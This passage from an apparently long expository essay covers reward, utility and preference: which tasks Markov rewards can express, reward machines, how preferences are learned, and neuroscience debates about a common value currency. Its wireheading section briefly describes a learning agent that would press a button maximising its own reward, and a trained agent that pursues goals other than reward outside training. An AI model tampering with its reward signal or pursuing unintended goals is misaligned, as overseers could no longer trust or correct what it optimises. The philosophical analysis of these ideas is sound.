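If $t$ is making the promise, the fifth axiom requires $0.5 - (-1) = \gamma(t)(0.5 - 1)$, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −3. A utility function over histories can represent these preferences, but a Markov reward that depends only on what she does each day cannot.

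### How much of the past can matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had shown that successively stronger conditions on preferences over histories give the utility function a simpler form:

| Condition, besides the four axioms | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| None | Any number |
| The past never changes how she ranks possible futures | A reward for each step, and a positive multiplier on what follows |
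| The past also never changes how much differences between futures matter | A plain sum of rewards |
| Only the first and last states matter | A number for the last state minus a number for the first |

The last row again assigns utility to states. The running score adds up the changes in the state's value, so a round trip from San Francisco totals zero and the \$150 in fares is a pure loss.

Ada and Ben's gardens show how this differs from adding up a value for each state along the way. Earlier, a flourishing garden was worth 3, a tidy one 2, an overgrown one 1 and a dead one 0, and the two gardeners tied when their employer averaged the two summers. If both gardens start dead and only changes count, Ada's gains 3 and then loses 2, for a total of 1, while Ben's gains 2 and stays there, for a total of 2. Both calculations use the same four numbers, so a utility function over states of the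 garden does not determine which running score to use.

### A task that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) approaches the question from the perspective of someone setting a task. Alice wants Bob to behave in a certain way, but she can only choose the rewards he will maximize. In one version, her task is a set of acceptable policies, and she needs rewards that make each of them better than every unacceptable one.

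Suppose Bob is a watchman who walks back and forth between two rooms. In each room he always shows either a red light or a blue one, and Alice wants the two rooms to have different colours. She doesn't mind which room is red. The reward can depend on the room Bob is in and the light he shows there. The value of a policy is then the total he earns in the first room plus the total he earns in the second. Writing the first room's colour first,

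$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue}),$$

because each side includes both colours in both rooms. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones. If Alice makes the acceptable policies equally good and as good as any policy can be, the others will be exactly as good. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which Bob may walk across a grid in any direction, as long as he always goes the same way.

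These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in batches of 200 for small environments, most with four states and three actions. Nearly every batch included some sets that no Markov reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithms efficiently find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be in.

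Bowling and colleagues trace tasks like the watchman's to a violation of their fifth axiom. After a red light Alice wants a blue one, and after a blue light she wants a red one, so the past reverses her ranking of what could come next, just as the promise did for the traveller. Another of Abel's examples requires Bob to follow a particular rule in a state he never reaches. Since the rule makes no difference to what happens, Bowling and colleagues do not count a preference about it as a goal. This excludes goals that concern what Bob is disposed to do as well as what he does.

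### Adding memory

A Markov reward can express the traveller's promise if her current state includes a note that she has yet to keep it. Taking the afternoon off then earns −1 when the note is there and 1 when it isn't. Reward machines do this systematically by adding a small memory that records the relevant part of the past. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner that completes the task receives 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum, so the machine has to record which metal the miner found.

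Some tasks need more memory than others. Ordinary reward machines have a fixed number of internal states, so they can't keep an unlimited count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends them with a richer language that can keep such a count.

An agent that dislikes risk may also need memory. Bowling and colleagues describe one that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it cares enough about having a predictable total, it should choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. A reward that does not depend on the first number cannot make this the only best policy. The agent can solve the problem by including its running total in its state. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports that recent work with such running totals also covers goals like keeping a total within a given range.

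Two 2026 papers connect step-by-step evaluation with dynamic consistency. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* allows preferences to depend on the whole past. One of its axioms requires the agent always to agree with her future self once she knows the next state. The traveller can meet this requirement, because she knows in advance that promising will change what she should do. Together, the axioms let an agent work out the value of a plan one step at a time. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and dynamic consistency to derive a reward and a discount, both of which may vary with the state and the action. It studies agents that choose partly at random, and applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment.

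### Adding more numbers

Alice could also keep two scores for the watchman, one counting rooms with a red light and one counting rooms with a blue light, and require each to be at least one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several scores of this kind can characterize any set of policies that do not use chance. But these scores do not combine into a single quantity to maximize, and Bowling and colleagues note that the extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms.

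Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity axiom. They consider an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any additional chance of it. The agent then needs two numbers, one for safety and one for ordinary reward, and uses the second only to break ties in the first. In their example, the agent gives up a high reward on one side of a map when the other side is safer, but goes for the reward when both sides are equally safe. They prove that such preferences still have a step-by-step form, with a pair of rewards at each step. However, two real routes will seldom be exactly equally safe, so an agent with these preferences would almost entirely ignore ordinary reward.

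*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. The traveller who had no view about some gambles between the dinner and the ceremony would have no single running score, even if the past never affected her preferences.

### Zero points and unfinished histories

Unlike an ordinary utility function, a running score has a zero that isn't arbitrary, because adding a fixed amount to the reward for every step would favour longer histories. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, only the unit of the rewards is arbitrary. A step has a reward of zero when the agent is indifferent between that step alone and the empty history. The theorem can fix the zero this way because it starts from preferences between histories of different lengths. The traveller's sister had no such preferences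 to work with when she tried to compare totals for different numbers of weddings.

A running score also needs a value for unfinished histories, but the traveller's utilities apply only to how the journey ends. Her expected utility at each moment can be used as the score. When she sets out by plane, it is 0.7. If the airline cancels the flight because of a storm, her score falls by 0.7, and if it doesn't, her score rises by 0.3. The average change is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$, as it must be when she conditionalizes. This score requires her probabilities as well as her utilities, and it changes when she gets news, even if she has done nothing.

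Finally, someone has to be able to calculate the score. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between rewards that an agent can calculate from its own observations and rewards that a designer calculates and supplies. If the traveller forgets that she made a promise, her sister can still deduct points for breaking it, but the traveller can't.

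## Where preferences come from, and whether utility can explain them

Every utility function so far was built from preferences that someone already had. But the traveller acquired her desire to go to weddings at some point in her life. De Font-Reaulx argues that the traveller's utility function cannot explain how she came to have this desire, because the function did not exist until she had it.

### The argument from learning

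The argument has five steps.

1. A utility function summarizes a ranking of target states. The ceremony has a utility of 1 because the traveller already ranks it first.
2. People learn most of their target states. Babies suckle without having to learn it, but nobody is born wanting to be at a wedding.
3. To learn which states to pursue, an agent needs something to optimize, a quantity that registers how well each state turned out. This is a success metric.
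4. Before the traveller ranked the ceremony and the dinner, she had no utility function over them. Her utility for the ceremony therefore cannot be the quantity that guided her as she learned to want it.
5. Some other success metric must have guided her.

De Font-Reaulx grants that nothing is formally wrong with the standard theory, and objects only to using its numbers to explain the preferences.

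Many preferences escape the argument because they depend on others. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she doesn't want flu. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to everything else she cares about. Suppose being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, flu is worth −10 and staying well is worth 0, and the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 0.2 to 0.05. Then

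$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = (-10) \times 0.05 - (-10) \times 0.2 = 1.5.$$

If she were immune anyway, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. Expected utility theory can explain this preference, although a list of her utilities alone would not show that the 1.5 depends on the −10. The argument applies to the −10 and to whatever else lies at the end of such a chain. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described a chain in which a man exercises to keep his health, and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain.

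Step 3 is the most doubtful. People pick up tastes from friends and advertisements, and someone who copies a friend's love of opera has not measured anything. A defender can reply that she will give up opera if she keeps finding it dull, so something must be measuring how dull she finds it.

De Font-Reaulx also argues for step 3 from the way people trade off what they know against what they might discover. Suppose a hotel guest has ten dinners ahead of her. The usual dish is worth 0.3 to her each time. A new dish is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and eating it once will settle which. Ten usual dinners are worth 3. If she tries the new dish on the first night and then sticks with the better one, she can expect

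$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-1 + 9 \times 0.3) = 5.85.$$

To work this out, she has to rate a dish she has never eaten on the same scale as one she knows. An agent can explore without doing this, for example by trying something at random one time in twenty, as many learning programs do. But it still needs some measure of how the experiment went.

### Fixed tastes and evolved measuring devices

One reply to the argument is that people never acquire their basic preferences. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that basic tastes stay the same over time and differ little between people. On their account, people want things they produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it, so she gets more enjoyment from each hour and listens more, although her taste for musical enjoyment hasn't changed.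 The traveller's liking for ceremonies may have grown in the same way, as she got to know the hymns and the other guests.

This removes the circularity, because the theory starts from preferences that nobody had to learn. But musical enjoyment isn't sold directly, so an economist can observe only the hours people spend on music and the concert tickets they buy. A growing skill at enjoying music and a growing taste for it predict the same purchases, so the economist can't tell which one changed. The theory also doesn't explain where the fixed tastes it assumes came from.

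Other economists used evolution to answer that question. Arthur Robson argued in 2001 that a creature with only built-in responses would do badly whenever it met a new situation. It would do better if it inherited a fixed sense of how much each kind of result matters and learned which actions lead to which results. This gives expected utility a biological purpose, with the creature inheriting its utilities and learning the probabilities.

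Rayo and Becker (2007) treated happiness as a measuring device that has a top and a bottom and can't register very small differences. Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she notices only differences of at least 1. If the scale covers harvests from 0 to 100 kilograms, she cannot distinguish harvests less than 10 kilograms apart. If all her options this season would yield between 40 and 60 kilograms, a scale covering only that range lets her notice a difference of 2 kilograms. The device therefore works best when it resets to the range she should expect. A harvest of 50 kilograms would score 10 in a year when she expected between 10 and 50, and 0 in a year when she expected between 50 and 90. These scores help her choose among her current options, but comparing her happiness across years would not show which harvest was larger.

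### What a good reward looks like

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulations to study which rewards would serve a creature best. They distinguish fitness, which measures how well a whole life went by evolution's standard, from reward, the number the creature learns from while it lives. The best reward function is the one that leads a given learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it might be born into.

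In the first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. Eating ended its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

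| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. That row penalizes thirst by 0.04, although thirst itself has no effect on fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. The penalty's size also mattered, because agents with much stronger rewards for quenching thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

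The second experiment was about curiosity. Food appeared in two closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it in the step right after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. This led the agent to learn to open boxes before there was any food, so it was ready when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating started learning only then.

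These results fit de Font-Reaulx's argument well. The reward exists before the agent prefers anything, and the agent learns from it to go to a particular corner, which becomes a target state. The simulations show that the metric an agent learns from can differ from the standard by which evolution selects agents, and that this difference can help the agent do better by that standard. They don't show that animals have rewards like these, since a computer found the rewards by searching a list that the researchers had drawn up.

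A reward can also guide an agent before it has any outcomes to rank. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz points out that a reward attaches only to a time, while a utility attaches to an outcome. An agent can therefore learn different things from the same rewards, depending on how it divides up the world. Suppose the traveller enjoyed three ceremonies with old friends but didn't enjoy three dinners with strangers. She will learn to prefer ceremonies if she sorts these occasions by event, or old friends if she sorts them by company.

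Aronowitz's own example is Masha, who has left the religion she grew up in but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans a meal. Aronowitz concludes that part of what Masha values survives in the questions she asks, and that a list of her rewards would leave it out.

### Reward as progress towards a goal

A programmer can simply write a reward function for a machine, but no one hands out points to animals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself what they are worth. They propose that it compares its present state with a desired one, and that reward is the progress it makes:

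$$R_{t+1} = \delta_t - \delta_{t+1},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the distance from the goal at time $t$.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and measure distance as on a map, by the square root of the sum of the squares. It starts at a distance of $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = 3.16$. One unit of food would reduce this to 3, a reward of 0.16. Three successive units of water would bring larger rewards:

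| | Water short by | Food short by | Distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | |
| After one unit of water | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| After two | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| After three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |

Each unit of water is worth less than the one before, because hunger makes up a growing share of the animal's remaining distance. Economists usually assume this diminishing value, but here it follows from having two needs at once.

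Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea from hunger and thirst to ambitions. On their account, a school pupil decides to become a lawyer and then acts to get closer to that goal, rather than searching through every possible career for the one with the highest total reward. In an experiment they describe, people filled an imaginary zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended on how many animals each offer contained and on which kind they lacked, and activity in one brain region tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance. But the payment rule gave people a good reason to balance the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show that they would treat money and friendship in the same way.

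Physical need does not explain all behaviour. Animals keep eating after researchers have put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink saccharin solution, which has no nutritional value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some actions are purely for pleasure.

Their more serious difficulty is explaining where the goals come from. If people choose goals for the reward they will bring, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that "we do not know how goals are computed". In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), de Font-Reaulx presents the problem as a regress. Someone who learns a new ultimate goal must have been optimizing for something while she learned it. If that was an earlier goal, she must have acquired that one somehow too. The regress could stop at inborn needs, such as food and warmth, from which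 people build more complex goals. But then those needs provide the success metric, and the view is a version of the one it was meant to replace.

### Wireheading and what trained agents aim at

Suppose, then, that the metric is an inborn signal, which food, sex and injury trigger without any learning. This suits the best-known account of how animals learn to predict reward, temporal-difference learning. An animal in state $s$ has an estimate, $V(s)$, of the reward to come. When it moves to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it corrects the estimate by

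$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the surprise. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese. If all the mouse's estimates start at 0 and cheese gives a reward of 1, then $\delta$ is 1, and the value of the sound goes up. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas recounts that researchers in the 1990s found that this formula closely describes the firing of neurons that release dopamine. These neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected.

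People can learn preferences from such signals, but it is hard to believe that they are trying to get as many of them as possible. If they were, science and love would be worth pursuing only as means to the signals that food, sex and safety trigger, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced those signals directly. This is called wireheading, after experiments in which animals worked to receive electrical brain stimulation. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard milder versions, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and that people can resist them when they stop to think.

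The AI researcher Alex Turner avoids the conclusion by denying that trained agents generally aim at reward. In Turner's view, reward shapes what an agent comes to want during training, which may be something other than reward. Similarly, someone who learned to like weddings because they were fun need not want fun for its own sake, and may turn down a pill that would provide it.

The way learning programs work gives this some support. *Reward Function Design* explains that in one common design, an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by the value function it has learned, without using the reward function. Training brings the two functions closer, but they can differ in situations unlike those in training. The agent may then pursue something that earns no reward, and if its training is over, nothing will correct it.

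Turner's claim about what an agent wants is compatible with the mathematics of what it eventually learns to do. Given unlimited experience of a small enough world, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used will find the actions that earn the most reward, whether or not the agent has any notion of reward. If that world contained a button that set the reward to its maximum, the agent would end up pressing it, although a person who has never tried the button can refuse to start.

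De Font-Reaulx agrees with Turner that reward is usually not a target state, but thinks it does more than shape habits. A creature that learns all its life must keep deciding whether to enjoy what it knows or look for something better, as the hotel guest did. De Font-Reaulx argues that the creature needs a quantity to optimize in order to make these decisions.

### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to separate two roles that a single number plays in the standard theory. The reward signal updates an agent's estimates, while the agent optimizes a different quantity, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. The agent never observes basic value directly, but the reward signal is evidence about it, as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is.

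Suppose someone offers the traveller durian, a strong-smelling fruit that she has never tried. Its basic value for her is either +1 or −1, and she thinks these equally likely, so its expected value is 0. If its value is +1, a taste gives her a pleasant signal with probability 0.8. If its value is −1, a taste gives her a pleasant signal with probability 0.3. She takes a bite and it is pleasant. By conditionalization,

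$$P(+1 \mid \text{pleasant}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73,$$

$$\text{expected value} = 0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times (-1) \approx 0.45.$$

A second pleasant bite would raise this to about 0.75, if the signals are independent given the fruit's true value. An unpleasant first bite would have lowered it to about −0.56.

Animals presumably don't do this arithmetic, but De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning reaches the same result if the signal is right on average. In this example, that means counting each pleasant bite as 1.8 and each unpleasant one as −2.2. If the durian's value is +1, the average signal is then $0.8 \times 1.8 - 0.2 \times 2.2 = 1$, and if its value is −1, the average is $0.3 \times 1.8 - 0.7 \times 2.2 = -1$. An animal that keeps a running average of the signal will get close to the durian's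 true value without representing any probabilities.

The theory explains what is wrong with wireheading. Suppose a device can make every bite pleasant. The probability of a pleasant signal is then 1 whether the fruit is good or bad, so the signal is no longer evidence, and the traveller's estimate stays at 0. Without the device, she can taste the durian and then eat a whole one only if the taste was pleasant, which is worth $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.25$ to her in advance. With the device on, tasting is worth nothing, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.25 to keep it switched off.

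This depends on her knowing about the device. If somebody had secretly switched it on, she would wrongly raise her estimate to 0.45. De Font-Reaulx compares a faked signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. But an illusion still looks the same once we know about it, and a creature that learns by running averages would keep learning from the faked signal. So the theory explains why people on reflection regard compulsive scrolling as a mistake, but it explains less well why they find it so hard to stop.

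It also allows estimates to change without a new signal. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. If desire were only a record of past rewards, reading a label could not change it so directly.

### Whether this rescues expected utility theory

The traveller who tastes the durian is maximizing expected utility. The fully described outcomes are "eats durian, and it is good" and "eats durian, and it is bad". Their utilities are fixed at +1 and −1, and only her probabilities change. The leaking tent example had the same structure, except that a guest can see whether a tent leaks. In this sense, de Font-Reaulx's view applies expected utility theory to an agent who is uncertain about her own utilities.

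It differs from the theory in where the numbers come from. If a theorist offers the traveller gambles after the first bite, her choices will give the durian a utility of 0.45, and after a second pleasant bite they will give it 0.75. Each figure correctly summarizes her preferences at the time, but neither explains them. The values +1 and −1, together with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, explain her preferences, and the theorist did not get these from her ranking of foods.

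A defender of the usual construction might try to get these numbers from a larger set of preferences, by offering her gambles like "durian if its basic value for you is +1, and otherwise nothing", but she would then need preferences about a hidden quantity she may never have thought of. Her choices between foods can't provide the numbers either, because a fruit that is certainly worth 0.45 and one that has a 0.73 chance of being worth +1 and is otherwise worth −1 are equally good to her. Only her interest in tasting again would distinguish them, just as the telephone call to the bride distinguished the two travellers who made the same choices.

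De Font-Reaulx therefore keeps the formula and the rule for learning but rejects the claim that utility is only a summary of preferences. This view is a form of realism, since basic value comes before preferences and helps to cause them.

The view also has to say what makes an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx answers that basic value is whatever quantity in the mind regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that nothing in the outside world need correspond to it. For example, if Kurt optimizes for holiness, we can explain what he does even if nothing is holy. That seems right as psychology, but it is hard to reconcile with the mathematical result that estimates converge on the true value when the evidence isn't systematically misleading. If nothing is holy, Kurt's estimates have no true value to converge on, and it is unclear in what sense his feelings of awe are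 evidence. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether anything in the world makes such estimates accurate.

Signals can mislead even where there is a true value. If the basic value of food is its healthiness but the signal responds to sugar, eating more will never correct the error. The 0.8 and the 0.3 are presumably inherited, since an agent would need some other evidence of basic value to learn them. So this account also relies on something inborn, although people inherit a way of learning from signals, not a desire for the signals themselves.

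### Is there a common currency in the brain?

De Font-Reaulx also relies on the claim that animals actually choose by a single quantity of value. Neuroscientists call this the common-currency hypothesis. If it is true, when the traveller chooses between a ceremony and a dinner, her brain gives each a number on one scale and compares the numbers. Haas describes the usual way of testing the hypothesis. Experimenters infer from a subject's choices how much it values each option, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with those values.

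In the best-known tests, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), if a monkey chooses three units of apple juice over one of grape half the time, then one unit of grape is worth three of apple. Some neurons fired according to the value of an offer, whichever juice it was. In a later study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found neurons whose response to a juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer. We would expect this if each juice had its own value, and it would help explain transitive choices, since a ranking by fixed values cannot form a cycle.

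The three-to-one ratio means only that the monkey is indifferent between one unit of grape juice and three units of apple juice. To conclude that grape juice is three times as valuable, we have to assume that the third unit of apple juice adds as much value as the first. So these choices alone do not give the interval scale that gambles provide.

In their critical review *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may not use such a scale by default. Economists traditionally say only that people choose as if they compared values, just as an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had mastered geometry. Hayden and Niv think neuroscientists have assumed that the brain must actually compare values.

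Hayden and Niv point out that most studies find neural signals that depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when a better one was also available and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Such a signal shows which option the animal prefers but not how much either is worth. A defender can reply that the neurons adjust to the range of rewards on offer, just as the forager's happiness did. Hayden and Niv consider it simpler to say that the neurons signal a preference, which would make their activity the result of a comparison rather than an input to it.

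A neuron may also respond to what an option is instead of what it is worth. In a study by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, monkeys chose between pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 millilitres of juice, and a computer could tell from brain activity which amount was on offer. But the activity might have differed between the four rewards without ranking them on a scale. As a stricter test, Hayden and Niv suggest showing a monkey two pictures together, each worth 0.05 millilitres, and checking whether its neurons respond as they do to a single picture worth 0.10. The total is the same, so the value should be too, even if each extra bit of juice adds less value than the last. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had run this test.

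Even with perfect recordings, a neuron that tracked choices would look exactly like one that tracked value, because the experimenter calculates an option's value from the animal's choices. Anything that influences choice, including attention and habit, will therefore be correlated with the calculated value. For example, showing people an item more often can make them choose it more often without making it any more useful to them.

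Later work has answered part of the criticism. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak electrical stimulation of this area in monkeys disrupted the comparison of offers' values without altering the values themselves. So the area does more than reflect choices made elsewhere in the brain. But Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can do without the area when they choose between things whose value they have experienced directly. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task and helps to predict what will happen, including how valuable it will be.

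Hayden and Niv propose instead that animals learn directly what to do, without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that learns this way may end up always taking the third, so its tendencies to choose the four actions are 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

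An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn like this. Volunteers learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When they then had to choose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair, they tended to choose the one from the losing pair, even though it sometimes lost and the other sometimes won. We would expect this if they had learned only which option in each pair to take and which to avoid, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

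Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that an agent using such methods, which learns directly what to do, can act without representing values but still needs them to learn. In the version that neuroscientists most often connect with the brain, one part of the system estimates how much reward to expect in each situation, and another part becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than that estimate. Hayden and Niv themselves describe it this way, and they accept that models which add up different kinds of reward assume a common scale.

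This matters for de Font-Reaulx's argument, which is about learning. The traveller may have no number in her head for the ceremony when she buys her ticket, but she may still have learned to want it from a quantity that measured how earlier weddings went. The studies of juice and choice therefore support the argument less than they first appear to, and the critics' alternative also undermines it less. The dopamine findings are more relevant, because they concern the surprise that an animal learns from.

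De Font-Reaulx also cites Chandra Sripada (2025), who defends the stronger view and holds that several lines of evidence support what he calls valuationism. According to Sripada, minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour, and a creature can have them without having any concept of value. If he is right, animals use such numbers to choose as well as to learn. The choices of Palminteri's volunteers are hard to explain on that view, unless the numbers they used were relative to the pair in which they had met each option. Relative numbers could still steer behaviour, but they would not form a single scale for comparing all options.
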